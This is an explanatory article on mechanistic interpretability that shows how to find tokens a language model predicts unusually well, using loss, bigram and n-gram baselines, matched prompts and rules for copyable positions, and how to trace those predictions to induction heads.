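# Finding the tokens a language model predicts unusually well and tracing them to mechanisms

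## Language model predictions and the parts that make them

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives every item in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A chatbot writes its answers by drawing one item according to these probabilities, adding it to the text, and running the model again. The probabilities depend on millions or billions of numerical weights, which are set by training on a large body of text rather than by a programmer. A person who opens the model's file sees only a long list of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out which computations those weights carry out.

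Researchers often pick a part of a language model, such as a single neuron, and ask what it does. They can also start with passages that contain some pattern, find the tokens the model predicts far better than a simple rule would, and trace those predictions back to the parts responsible.

### Tokens and loss

The items in the vocabulary are tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A common word is usually a single token, while a rarer one is split into several. The split can also depend on whether there is a space before the word. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the name "Ralph", which is one token with a space in front but becomes "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph, where there is no space. The models in that paper had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

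Suppose a text names "Mr. Dursley" and some lines later reaches "Mrs. Durs". The next token is "ley".

The wording simplifies the opening of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, which has become a common example in this literature. Elhage and colleagues showed how a small model processes the book's first paragraph and told readers to look at the pieces of "Dursley". *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024), a mathematical study of how models learn to copy from earlier text, quotes the same opening. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, determines where the name is split.

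Researchers score a prediction by the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss on that token is minus the natural logarithm of this probability, measured in nats, and lower is better. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Assigning equal probability to 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8.

A difference of one nat in loss always corresponds to the same ratio of probabilities, about 2.72 to 1. A small increase in a low probability can therefore reduce the loss more than a large increase in a high one. Raising a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the loss by about 0.6 nats, while raising it from 0.0001 to 0.01 reduces it by 4.6 nats, even though the token is still unlikely.

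The loss uses a logarithm so that the losses on single tokens add up to the loss on the whole text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) starts from the chain rule of probability, under which the probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum.

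Training lowers a language model's average loss over an enormous number of tokens. The average is a poor guide for finding mechanisms because it combines predictable tokens, such as "ley", with tokens nobody could predict well, such as the first word of a new chapter. Two models with the same average can also differ widely on individual tokens. For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) took 10,000 tokens, each from a different piece of text, and recorded the probability that each of many saved copies of their models assigned to each token.

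### Predicting from counts

A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens, and a bigram model predicts the next token from the current one alone. Its probability for B after A is the number of times the pair AB occurs in a large text, divided by the number of times A occurs. These counts capture a surprising amount. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack", so a bigram model can predict it without any information about politics.

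An n-gram is a run of n adjacent tokens, and longer n-grams use more of the preceding text. A trigram model looks up the last two tokens, and a 4-gram model looks up the last three. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs and 125 trillion possible triples, and most of the triples never occur in any text, so they have no counts. A longer window also doesn't help much with a name that last appeared two hundred tokens ago. The counts come from the training text and stay the same whatever the current passage contains.

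If the training text included the Harry Potter novels, a plain bigram table could give "ley" a high probability after "Durs" without using the earlier "Mr. Dursley". A low loss on "ley" could therefore come from bigram statistics or from copying the name from the passage. This is why researchers compare the model with a simpler predictor, the baseline, before they call a prediction surprising. The bigram table would be of little use for an invented surname, because it would hold few or no counts for the name.

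### From tokens to logits

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes all the tokens of a text through a stack of layers with the same structure. GPT-3 has 96 layers, but researchers first worked out how transformers copy text by studying models with two.

The model first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector, or list of numbers. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each position in the text to which every later component adds its output. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel. Whatever an early layer adds to the stream remains available to later layers unless a component cancels it, and the stream itself does no processing.

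A standard layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. If h is the vector at some position before the layer, then

after attention: h′ = h + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

after the MLP: h″ = h′ + (output of the MLP)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll this recursion and arrive at a plain sum: the final vector equals the embedding plus everything that every component wrote along the way. Much of the work of tracing a prediction rests on this sum.

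Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream at every position. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at each position up to and including the current one. It divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in the key, which keeps the scores moderate. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at the current position.

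An attention head's queries and keys determine where its information comes from, and its values and outputs determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment on models that have attention heads but no MLPs. If we run such a model once, record all the attention weights, and run it again with the weights frozen at those values, its output is a linear function of the input tokens, so all the nonlinearity comes from how the model computes where the heads attend.

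In the running example, a head at the second "Durs" might place most of its weight on the earlier "ley" and write a vector that favours "ley" as the next token. Since "Durs" and "ley" have nothing in common as tokens, the head's query can match that position only if another head in an earlier layer contributes to the match.

The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, passes each number in the result through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for the individual numbers that come out of the nonlinear function. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the residual stream and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by how strongly it responds.

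MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, and researchers have found them much harder to interpret than attention heads. A single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, so many researchers have moved from studying neurons to studying features. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in a model's internal vectors, often a direction, that corresponds to a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour related to that concept.

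After the last layer, one more matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(logit of i) ÷ sum of exp(logit of j) over all tokens j

The predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, while adding 1 to the logit of "ley" alone multiplies its odds relative to each other token by about 2.72.

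Because the unembedding is linear, it can act on each part of the sum separately. Ferrando and colleagues write a token's logit as the sum of contributions from the embedding, each attention head and each MLP. However, transformers also rescale the residual stream at various points, a step called layer normalisation, and the size of the rescaling depends on the whole vector. The split into contributions is therefore exact only if we hold the rescaling fixed at the value it took on that input.

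### What it means to reverse-engineer a prediction

A transformer with no layers has only an embedding and an unembedding. It cannot pass information between positions, so it can at best imitate a bigram table. Elhage and colleagues started with this model, then added attention layers one at a time, leaving out the MLPs.

With a single attention layer, the model adds skip-trigrams to its bigram table. A skip-trigram has the form A … B C, where an A somewhere earlier in the text, combined with the current token B, raises the probability of C. One head might learn "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", but it would then also make the nonsensical "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The current token, "in" or "at", affects how much the head attends to "keep", but which tokens the head makes more likely depends on "keep" alone. The head cannot favour "mind" after "in" and "bay" after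 "at", so it raises the probability of both words in both places.

This is a small but complete example of reverse engineering. The way one component works explains an odd pattern in the predictions, and the explanation also covers cases nobody had looked at yet. Elhage and colleagues compare reverse engineering a model to recovering readable source code from a program's compiled binary.

The usual result of such work is a circuit. Barez and colleagues treat the whole model as a graph of components joined by the paths along which information flows. A circuit is a part of that graph whose components and connections together contribute to some behaviour. The nodes may be attention heads and MLPs, or finer units such as features. The best-known circuit in language models contains only two kinds of attention head. One is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token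 and promotes the token that followed it.

Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a behaviour over a collection of examples. Others trace a single prediction on a single input. Researchers who start from well-predicted tokens need both approaches, because they begin with one "ley" in one passage and hope to reach a general claim about names or repetition. That generalization can fail, since different circuits can yield the same prediction. In their one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from the fragment "R" back to the whole word " Ralph" and raise the probability of "alph". An induction head would also favour "alph" if the pieces "R" and "alph" had already appeared in that order. The induction rule works for any two tokens, as Olsson and colleagues stress, but the one-layer head has to learn each name separately.

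How much of a model one must explain before claiming to understand it remains a matter of taste. Elhage and colleagues write that no mystery remains about the algorithm of their one-layer models, but they compare such a model to a large database, because a person can know exactly how to query it and still be unable to hold its contents in mind.

### An exercise for small models

At the end of 2022, an interpretability researcher published a long list of open problems for people entering the field. One problem let readers choose what to investigate by starting from text. They would run small models over a lot of text with interesting patterns, find the tokens the models predict really well, and try to work out what is going on inside the models. The problem's difficulty rating ranged from a beginner's project of a few days to a few months of work.

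The list came with twelve models, each with one to four layers. Some had only attention heads, and others also had MLPs. Python code made up a fifth of the models' training text, and its regular structure makes it a good place to look for patterns.

Researchers study such small models partly for convenience. Few steps separate the input tokens from the output logits, and in a one-layer model each neuron's output goes straight to the logits. More importantly, researchers hoped that the mechanisms they found would also appear in models people actually use. Induction heads were an encouraging precedent, since Elhage and colleagues found them in a two-layer model and reported that large models form many of them, built on the same principle. They also warned that methods limited to attention heads apply to less of a large model than the one third of its weights outside the MLPs, because many heads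 interact with MLPs.

In July 2024, the list's author added a notice that it was fairly out of date and no longer a reliable guide to problems worth working on, giving the absence of sparse autoencoders as an example. These are auxiliary networks that break a model's internal vectors into a large number of features, only a few of which are active on any one token. They give researchers different parts to trace a prediction back to, but the prediction of one token is still the usual place to begin. Barez and colleagues observe that most circuit-finding methods in use today explain how a model produces one specific token, and that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to analyse.

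## Choosing text with patterns and marking the tokens that could be copied

A search that starts from text can only find mechanisms that the model uses on that text. In varied prose, low losses have many small causes that are hard to tell apart, such as grammar, spelling and stock phrases. Researchers therefore prefer passages in which some tokens are predictable for a reason known in advance, and they need a rule for identifying those tokens.

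### Text worth running

Repeats are the easiest pattern to find. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, note that coherent documents repeat many sequences, such as "the Dursleys" in Harry Potter and "public static void" in Java code. Court opinions repeat case names, and emails repeat signatures. Sampling widely helps because a pattern that is common in one kind of text can be rare in another. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, sampled 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen datasets, including code, patents, legal opinions, scientific papers and Enron emails.

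Other patterns determine a token that has not appeared yet. In Python code, an opening bracket determines the matching closing bracket, and an object's type limits the methods that can follow the dot (a list has "append", a dictionary has "update"). In a numbered list, lines that start with "1." and "2." predict one that starts with "3.".

Templates often mix repetition with a small transformation. An organisation's full name may come just before its initials in brackets, so "Northern Harbour Union (" leads to "NHU". An email address often repeats its owner's name in lower case. A translation changes the text more, because the original sentence determines the meaning of the next word without containing that word. An attention head that repeats earlier tokens exactly could predict a repeated signature but would help little with a translation.

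### Natural text, random tokens and matched prompts

Researchers can study copying in ordinary text, in nonsense, or in pairs of nearly identical prompts. Each choice excludes different explanations.

Ordinary text shows whether a mechanism matters on the kind of input the model was trained for. If a head helps to predict names in real novels, its behaviour is not limited to strange prompts. But ordinary text does not rule out rival explanations for the prediction of "ley", such as bigram statistics or memory of the book.

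Random tokens rule out most of these rival explanations. The usual test, which *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still uses, draws a sequence of tokens uniformly at random and repeats it once. The first half is unpredictable, so a model can do no better there than give every token equal probability. Once the repeat has begun, the model can predict every remaining token by copying. Grammar, meaning and memory don't help, because the sequence is meaningless and wasn't in the training data. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by this test, as the heads that raise the probability of the correct token when such a sequence repeats.

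Sequence length matters. Şahin and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 25 tokens and had the model predict the last token of the repeat. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, ordinary transformers did worse as the distance between the original and the repeat grew. Long sequences also contain accidental matches. Among 1,000 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, about ten pairs will be the same token, and a model that looks up what followed such a token will find two different answers.

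Random tokens can only reveal word-for-word copying, so a test that uses nothing else will miss heads that copy whole words as units of meaning. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that language models have such heads alongside the ones that copy single tokens. The token-level heads were vital for copying nonsense, while the word-level heads were responsible for translating words. Disabling the token-level heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied exactly.

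Language models can use different mechanisms to predict even exact repetition in different settings. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compared natural prompts with prompts built to demonstrate repetition. Some attention heads contributed in both settings, although they became active later in the natural prompts, and each setting also had its own mechanism. A circuit found on constructed repeats therefore also needs to be tested on ordinary text.

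Repeating a passage of real prose brings back some explanations other than copying for correct predictions. Şahin and colleagues repeated text from Wikipedia articles, and a model they had trained to copy less still predicted some of the final tokens. Early in its training, it did about as well when the passage appeared only once, so ordinary knowledge of language could explain those successes.

A researcher can also write matched prompts, which differ in one detail, and compare them so that what they share cancels out. Suppose one prompt asks for the city of the Eiffel Tower and the other for the city of the Colosseum. Both make European capitals likely, and "Paris" and "Rome" are both common tokens. Subtracting the logit of "Rome" from the logit of "Paris" removes much of this shared background. The result equals the difference between the two tokens' log probabilities, so it is also how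 much lower the loss would be if the next token were "Paris" rather than "Rome".

The same idea works for copying. One prompt could introduce "Mr. Dursley" and the other "Mr. Durston", with both ending at "Mrs. Durs". If the model copies from earlier in the prompt, the logit of "ley" minus the logit of "ton" should be higher in the first prompt. A bigram table would give the same difference in both prompts, because the current token is the same. The prompts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions correspond.

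*France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026), a study of sentences that name the same alternative twice, used matched prompts to examine induction heads. In the critical prompts, but not in the controls, the heads attended strongly to the item the model was to repeat. This comparison links the heads to the repetition but does not prove that they cause it.

A matched pair tests only the detail that differs. If "Dursley" and "Durston" give the expected result, we learn little about three-part names or names that last appeared a thousand tokens ago.

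### Making the prompt small and trying to break it

The 2022 list of open problems recommends that newcomers study answers that consist of a single token. Once a model has seen the first token of a longer answer, the rest is easier to predict and may depend on a much simpler circuit. In the running example, the model has to choose a surname after "Mrs.", but after "Durs" it only has to complete that surname. The total loss on "Dursley" would combine the losses from these two tasks.

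The prompt should also be short, because each sentence is another possible source of the information behind the prediction. If a model predicts a name well on a full page, the researcher can delete sentences until the prediction fails, then keep the shortest version that worked.

Searching for failures is just as important, because it's easy to invent an elaborate explanation for a simple behaviour. A model that gives French as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux might have stored a fact about her, or it might have learned only that French-sounding surnames go with the word "French", which a skip-trigram could do. To find out, the researcher could try people with French-sounding names who grew up speaking another language. For "ley", the researcher could remove the earlier "Mr. Dursley". If the prediction is just as good without it, the model didn't need to copy.

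### Three rules for marking copyable positions

Researchers can inspect a few prompts by hand, but they need a rule to find copyable positions among millions of tokens. A position is copyable if the current token appeared earlier in the context and the token that followed it there is also the correct next token here. Published papers use quite different rules to identify these positions.

Take a short text with an invented surname, "Mr. Zeldrick smiled. Mrs. Zeldrick", and suppose the tokenizer cuts it into ten pieces:

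Mr | . | Zel | drick | smiled | . | Mrs | . | Zel | drick

**Any repeated pair.** Şahin and colleagues mark a position if its token and the token before it have already occurred together, in that order, earlier in the context. In symbols, they mark position j if there is an earlier position i such that

x(i−1) = x(j−1) and x(i) = x(j)

where x(j) is the token at position j. The rule marks the last two tokens of the example. "Zel" has already followed a full stop, and "drick" has already followed "Zel". The third full stop remains unmarked, although full stops occurred earlier, because none of them followed "Mrs". A single repeated token isn't enough, since an induction head has to match the token before the one it predicts.

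The researchers devised the rule for a training method called HAPAX, which leaves the marked positions out of the loss so that training encourages copying less. The method is named after *hapax legomena*, the linguists' term for words that appear only once in a text. The rule marked 31.7% of the training data (13.2 billion of 41.7 billion tokens), which came from the Pile, a large public collection of text.

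A second version also accepts similar tokens. It compares the embeddings of two tokens by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For example, "National" with and without a leading space are different tokens, but their similarity is 0.84. Şahin and colleagues counted two pairs as a match when the similarity between their first tokens and the similarity between their second tokens both exceeded 0.3. This raised the share of marked tokens to 52.5%.

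They chose 0.3 because it admits about four close neighbours per token on average, to cover differences in capital letters, leading spaces and endings such as "ing". These neighbours differed from the original token by an average of 3.65 single-character edits, which is a lot for a short word. The wider rule therefore catches some pairs that are clearly not repeats, and they treat it as a stress test.

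**Uncommon repeated pairs.** Baker and colleagues looked for the induction pattern u v … u v, where u and v are single tokens and any number of tokens, including none, may come between the pairs. They required that v follow u no more than 5% of the time in samples from the Pile. They also excluded pairs containing any of a short list of very common tokens, including the comma, the full stop, "the", "to" and "and".

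In the example, this rule marks "drick" but not "Zel", because the token before "Zel" is a full stop. Baker and colleagues needed the distinction for their work on susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a model respond to changes in the data. They used a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens, so words split into more pieces than in most models. A rule based on adjacent tokens will mark different positions in the same text if the tokenizer changes.

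In 2022, researchers testing an explanation of induction heads in a two-layer model chose a list of current tokens after which copying usually helps, rather than checking whether the next token was a repeat. They made the list by comparing two simple predictors over a large body of text. One was a bigram model. The other started from the bigram probability and adjusted it according to what had followed the same token earlier in the passage.

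Suppose the current token is A and the token that comes next is B. Let p be the bigram probability of B after A. Let m be the number of earlier A's in the passage that B followed, and n the number that some other token followed. The adjusted predictor uses

log-odds of B = log(p ÷ (1 − p)) + β × (m − n)

where β is a weight that the researcher chooses. The probability is then 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−log-odds)).

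If p is 0.05, β is 2, and B followed A both times A appeared earlier, the log-odds rise by 4, from −2.94 to 1.06, which gives a probability of 0.74. The loss falls from 3.0 to 0.30 nats. Each earlier match multiplies the odds by about 7.4, so rare pairs need more matches to reach the same probability. If p were 0.001, the same two matches would raise the probability only to about 0.05.

Copying can also make the prediction worse. If A had appeared twice before, followed by other tokens both times, the probability of B would fall from 0.05 to about 0.001 and the loss would rise from 3.0 to 6.9 nats. With these numbers, copying lowers the loss by 2.7 nats when it is right and raises it by 3.9 when it is wrong, so it has to be right more than about six times in ten to lower the average loss.

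The researchers averaged both losses over every occurrence of A and kept A on their list if the adjusted predictor beat the bigram model by at least a small threshold. They then tested their explanation on all positions whose current token was on the list, whatever came next. If "Zel" were on the list, the test would include both the first and second "drick" in the example, although there was nothing to copy the first time.

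Selecting positions by a list of current tokens has the advantage of keeping a head's failures in the sample. The pair rules use the answer to select the position, so a head that always repeated what came before, sensibly or not, would look excellent on marked positions because its mistakes would all fall on unmarked ones.

### Where the rules disagree

Several ordinary cases separate the rules.

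| Case | Any repeated pair | Uncommon repeated pair | List of current tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "of the" for the second time | Marked | Not marked | Included only if "of" is on the list |
| "Anna" led to "Morrow" and then "Zel"; now "Zel" follows "Anna" again | Marked | Marked if the pair is uncommon | Included only if "Anna" is on the list |
| " Ralph" earlier; now "R" and then "alph" | "alph" not marked | "alph" not marked | Included only if "R" is on the list |

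A bigram model already gives "the" a high probability after "of", so a repeat of the pair adds little. "Of" is also unlikely to be on the list of current tokens, because so many words can follow it that repeating the last one would often be wrong.

In the Anna case, a pair rule checks only whether the pair has occurred, so it would equally have marked "Morrow". The model has to predict which of the two surnames comes next, and repetition alone doesn't determine which. It could favour the more recent one or use earlier context. In the formula, one match and one mismatch cancel, so the probability stays at the bigram model's value.

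In the Ralph case, the pair rules make the opposite error and miss copying. The one-layer heads that Elhage and colleagues found for this name copy it in an ordinary sense, but neither rule marks "alph" unless the name's two fragments have already appeared side by side. The version with similar tokens doesn't reliably help because it compares tokens one at a time. It can match "National" with and without a space, but it can't match one token to a sequence of two. Copying may therefore still explain the low loss at an unmarked position.

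### What the percentages count

The 31.7% figure is the share of positions in the Pile where copying would have given the right token, whether or not a model copied. Many of the marked tokens belong to pairs such as "of the", which a model could predict without an earlier example. The rule also depends only on the text, so it marks the same positions whether the model predicts them well or badly.

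Researchers who want a stronger link to copying restrict the rule to pairs that were rare in training. *Just read twice* (2024) explains that a model probably hasn't memorised a pair it has hardly ever seen, so it has to rely on the context to predict the second token. With a cutoff of 1,250 occurrences in training, *Zoology* (2023) marked about 6.4% of validation tokens from the Pile, about a fifth of the share that Şahin and colleagues found. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different tokenizers.

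In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) applied a similar cutoff, 1,250 occurrences per 10 billion tokens, to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and marked only 1.7% of tokens. They attribute part of the gap from *Zoology* to differences in the text and the tokenizer, so a percentage from one collection is a poor estimate for another. The strict rule also discards real copying when the copied pair is common.

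Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a standard transformer with about 340 million weights and measured its loss on 16 million tokens that it had not seen in training. The average loss was 0.89 nats on the marked tokens and 2.39 nats on the others.

They also followed individual rare tokens through each passage. The model's loss averaged 5.79 nats at a rare token's first appearance. At the second appearance, if the first was at most 511 tokens back, the loss was 4.03 nats when the preceding token differed from the first time and 1.79 when it was the same. Having already seen a rare word helps the model somewhat, but a matching preceding token gives it an exact cue for when to repeat the word. The groups contain different words, which may explain some of the gap, but copying by induction would produce this pattern.

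### Replacing a famous name with an invented one

Rarity is only an indirect guide to what a model has memorised, because a famous passage can contain an unusual name that the model has memorised. Changing the name tests for memorisation more directly.

Suppose a researcher replaces every "Dursley" in the opening of the Harry Potter book with "Zeldrick". The grammar, the story and the distance between the mentions stay almost the same, but memory of the book no longer helps with the surname. If the loss on "drick" is high at the first mention and low at the second, the model must have used something in the passage. In the original text, the loss on "ley" might already be low at the first mention, in which case a low loss at the second would be weak evidence of copying. The researcher still has to check the bigram counts for the new name, because an invented surname can contain a common pair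 of tokens.

The test can also make memory and copying favour different tokens. The researcher changes the surname in the earlier mentions and ends the prompt at "Mrs.", before any part of the surname. Copying then favours "Zel", while memory of the book favours "Durs".

Lindqvist and Orvieto ran a test of this kind on trivia questions that came with a supporting document. They replaced the answer in the document with a different one and checked which answer the model gave. Their standard transformer gave the substituted answer in 16.4% of cases with the original question-style prompt, and in 73.8% when the prompt instead ended with the four words that came just before the answer in the document. Some of the remaining answers may have been errors rather than memorized answers. Still, a researcher who had tried only the questions, which gave the model no exact phrase to match, would have badly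 underestimated how well it can copy.

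## Deciding which tokens are predicted better than expected

A rule for copyable positions marks where repetition would give the right token, but it doesn't measure how well a model did there. Sorting tokens by the model's loss and reading those with the lowest loss mostly finds tokens that almost any model would get right.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the loss on about 10 million held-out tokens from the Pile for several Pythia models, a family of public transformers of different sizes. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. These near-zero losses contributed little to the average loss, which came mainly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits (about 3.5 to 6.9 nats).

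Even if only a tenth of ten million tokens had near-zero losses, a researcher who sorted them by loss would have a million to read, and their order would mean very little. A token with a probability of 0.9999 would rank above one with 0.999, although their losses differ by less than 0.001 nats. Sorting by loss also misses predictions that are impressive but uncertain. Giving an invented surname a 20% chance after "Mrs." is remarkable, but the loss of 1.6 nats would put it far down the list.

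### Measuring the gain

The usual remedy is to score the same token with a simpler predictor and subtract:

gain over baseline = log p(model) − log p(baseline)

Here p is the probability each predictor gave to the token that came next. The gain is the baseline's loss minus the model's loss. A gain of 0 means both gave the token the same probability, and a gain of 2.3 nats means the model gave it about ten times the baseline's probability.

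The probabilities in this table are invented, with a bigram model as the baseline.

| Next token | Model's probability | Bigram probability | Model's loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ley" after "Durs" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "drick" after "Zel", second mention | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.11 | 9.1 |
| "Zel" after "Mrs.", second mention | 0.20 | 0.00001 | 1.6 | 9.9 |
| First word of a new chapter | 0.01 | 0.008 | 4.6 | 0.2 |

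The token "ley" ranks first by loss but last by gain. The gain can't exceed the baseline's loss, because the model's probability can't exceed 1. If the bigram table gives "ley" a probability of 0.90, the largest possible gain is 0.11 nats, however the model computes its prediction.

A model's improvement over the baseline has no upper limit when the baseline is badly wrong, and this can distort the ranking. The 2022 list of open problems suggests counting any log probability below −6 (a probability of about 0.0025) as −6, so that a search doesn't simply return the tokens on which the baseline failed worst.

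Without the floor, the gain for "drick" is −0.1 − (−9.2) = 9.1 nats. With the floor, it is −0.1 − (−6) = 5.9 nats. If the baseline had given "drick" a probability of one in a million, the gain would be 13.7 nats without the floor but still 5.9 with it. The floor lowers the gain for "Zel" from 9.9 to 4.4 nats, so "drick" now ranks above it.

The floor should apply to both predictors. Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the baseline gives it 0.00001. The model's probability is a hundred times higher, a gain of 4.6 nats, but neither prediction is useful. With the floor applied to both, the gain is zero. The floor's exact value is a matter of judgement, and another entry in the same list mentions −5.

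### Counts and shallower models

A large gain over a bigram model shows that the language model used something besides the current token. The gain could come from copying, but also from grammar, the topic of the passage or a stock phrase. Comparing against a 5-gram model rules out most short stock phrases.

Bigram counts cause problems for the tokens that matter most here. If "drick" never followed "Zel" in the counted text, its bigram probability is zero and the gain is infinite. Researchers therefore smooth the counts, for example by mixing the bigram probability with the token's overall frequency. Suppose "drick" makes up one token in a million. If the overall frequency gets a weight of 0.1, the baseline probability is 0.0000001 and the gain is 16.0 nats. With a weight of 0.5, the gain is 14.4 nats. This difference comes entirely from the arbitrary choice of weight, and a floor of −6 on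 the log probability removes it.

*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) used a cruder method called Stupid Backoff. When a 5-gram has no count, the method uses the 4-gram instead and multiplies the score by 0.4, and so on down to single tokens. The scores don't add up to one, so they can rank candidate words but can't be used directly in the formula for gain.

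Their 5-gram scores agreed less with the predictions of larger models, with a rank correlation of 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter one. A gain over n-grams is therefore less help in narrowing down the cause in a large model, because more of its predictions depart from the counts. However, they counted n-grams in Wikipedia text, while the Pythia models were trained on the Pile. A researcher measuring gains should count n-grams in the model's own training text, because otherwise some of the gain will only reflect the difference between the two collections.

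A shallower neural network is a stronger baseline. Comparing a one-layer model that has MLPs with a one-layer model that has only attention heads picks out the tokens where MLPs help. Comparing attention-only models with one and two layers should pick out the tokens where induction helps, since induction needs two heads in different layers. The 2022 list proposes this second comparison as a test of the method. If a search for large gains doesn't lead to induction heads, which researchers already know about, it's unlikely to find anything new.

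Besides depth, two networks also differ in the random weights they start training from. Training the shallower model twice from different initial weights would show how much of the gain comes from this difference alone.

Michaud and colleagues compared models of many sizes instead of two. The loss on most tokens fell gradually as model size increased, but on some it dropped abruptly from one size to the next. They suggest that the loss drops abruptly when predicting a token depends on a single skill and gradually when it depends on several. If they are right, the abrupt cases are the best to trace, since a single mechanism may account for most of the gain. But the examples they printed were extreme, and their theory of separate skills is still a hypothesis.

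### The same model with less context

A researcher can avoid differences between networks by using one model as its own baseline. The model scores a token twice, once with the whole context and once with only the last k tokens:

gain from distant text = log p(token given all earlier tokens) − log p(token given the last k tokens)

If the shorter context leaves out the first "Zeldrick", the gain on the second "drick" measures how much the missing text helped.

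Small gains of this kind are very common. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports tests of three long-context models with 2,000 to 64,000 tokens of context. In almost all settings, doubling the context made more than 40% of tokens easier to predict. A rule that accepted any positive gain would select nearly half of the text, so the search needs a threshold.

Tokens with large gains are also useful for evaluating models. Researchers usually report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss in nats. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), several groups found that perplexity on long texts didn't track how well models understood them. When Fang and colleagues computed perplexity only on tokens that are sensitive to the context, it did track performance on long-context tasks.

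Cutting the context at a fixed distance also removes earlier information about topic and style. Deleting only the passage that the model might be copying gives a more precise comparison. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested pretrained models on a repeated passage, with and without the original before it. Even without the original, a model can predict some of the passage because it receives the correct preceding tokens at every step. The difference between the two scores measures how much the original helped.

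Shuffling the earlier text tests whether the model uses word order. If a researcher scrambles everything except the last sentence, "Zel" and "drick" are still in the context but probably no longer side by side, so an induction head could not predict "drick" by copying the token that followed "Zel" earlier. If the model predicts "drick" much better from the original text than from the shuffled text, that would suggest it uses the order of the earlier tokens and not just their presence. However, scrambled text is very different from the training data, and the model may predict badly for that reason alone. Shuffling whole sentences disrupts the text less, but it keeps "Zel" next to "drick", so it can't test for induction within a name.

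### Before and after induction heads form

Comparing a model with an earlier checkpoint of itself shows what it learned between the two checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues used this baseline to study a short period early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, when induction heads form abruptly. They scored the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* with the checkpoints from the start and end of this period.

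Most of the changes were on tokens that occur several times in the paragraph. The later model was better at predicting sequences that had already appeared. One of the clearest gains was on the last of the four tokens in " The Dursleys", which appears several times. The later model was also noticeably worse at predicting the first " Mrs Potter". Both earlier instances of " Mrs" were followed by " Dursley", so a model that repeats what came before would predict " Dursley" again.

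The negative gain is arguably stronger evidence of copying than the positive one. Many kinds of learning could improve the prediction of a repeated name, including better memory for a famous book. But it's hard to see why general improvement would make a model worse at " Mrs Potter", whereas a model that copies would be expected to make that error. A search that keeps only the largest positive gains would miss the negative one.

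Olsson and colleagues described the paragraph as anecdotal and offered it for intuition. The choice of checkpoints also matters, because a model learns other things besides induction heads during 2.5 billion tokens of training. Using checkpoints that are closer together reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, so a researcher still has to test whether the induction heads cause the change.

### Models with and without attention

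Comparing models with different architectures can show what a particular component makes possible. *Zoology* compared transformers with models that replace attention with convolutions, training both kinds at several sizes on 10 billion tokens of the Pile. Convolutions combine each position with earlier ones using weights that don't depend on the text. Most of the convolutional models also had gating, which multiplies the result by numbers computed from the input.

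They then divided the validation tokens into the 6.4% that completed a repeated but rare pair and all the rest. To find how much of the transformers' advantage came from the rare repeats, they computed

share of the gap = (gap on rare repeats × their fraction of all tokens) ÷ average gap

A transformer with 360 million weights had a loss of 0.69 nats on the rare repeats, compared with 1.57 for H3, a gated model of about the same size. Rare repeats make up 6.4% of tokens, so this gap of 0.88 nats adds 0.056 nats to the average gap between the two models. The average gap was 0.09 nats, so rare repeats account for about 62% of it, close to the published 65.8%. Across the gated models, the share averaged 82%.

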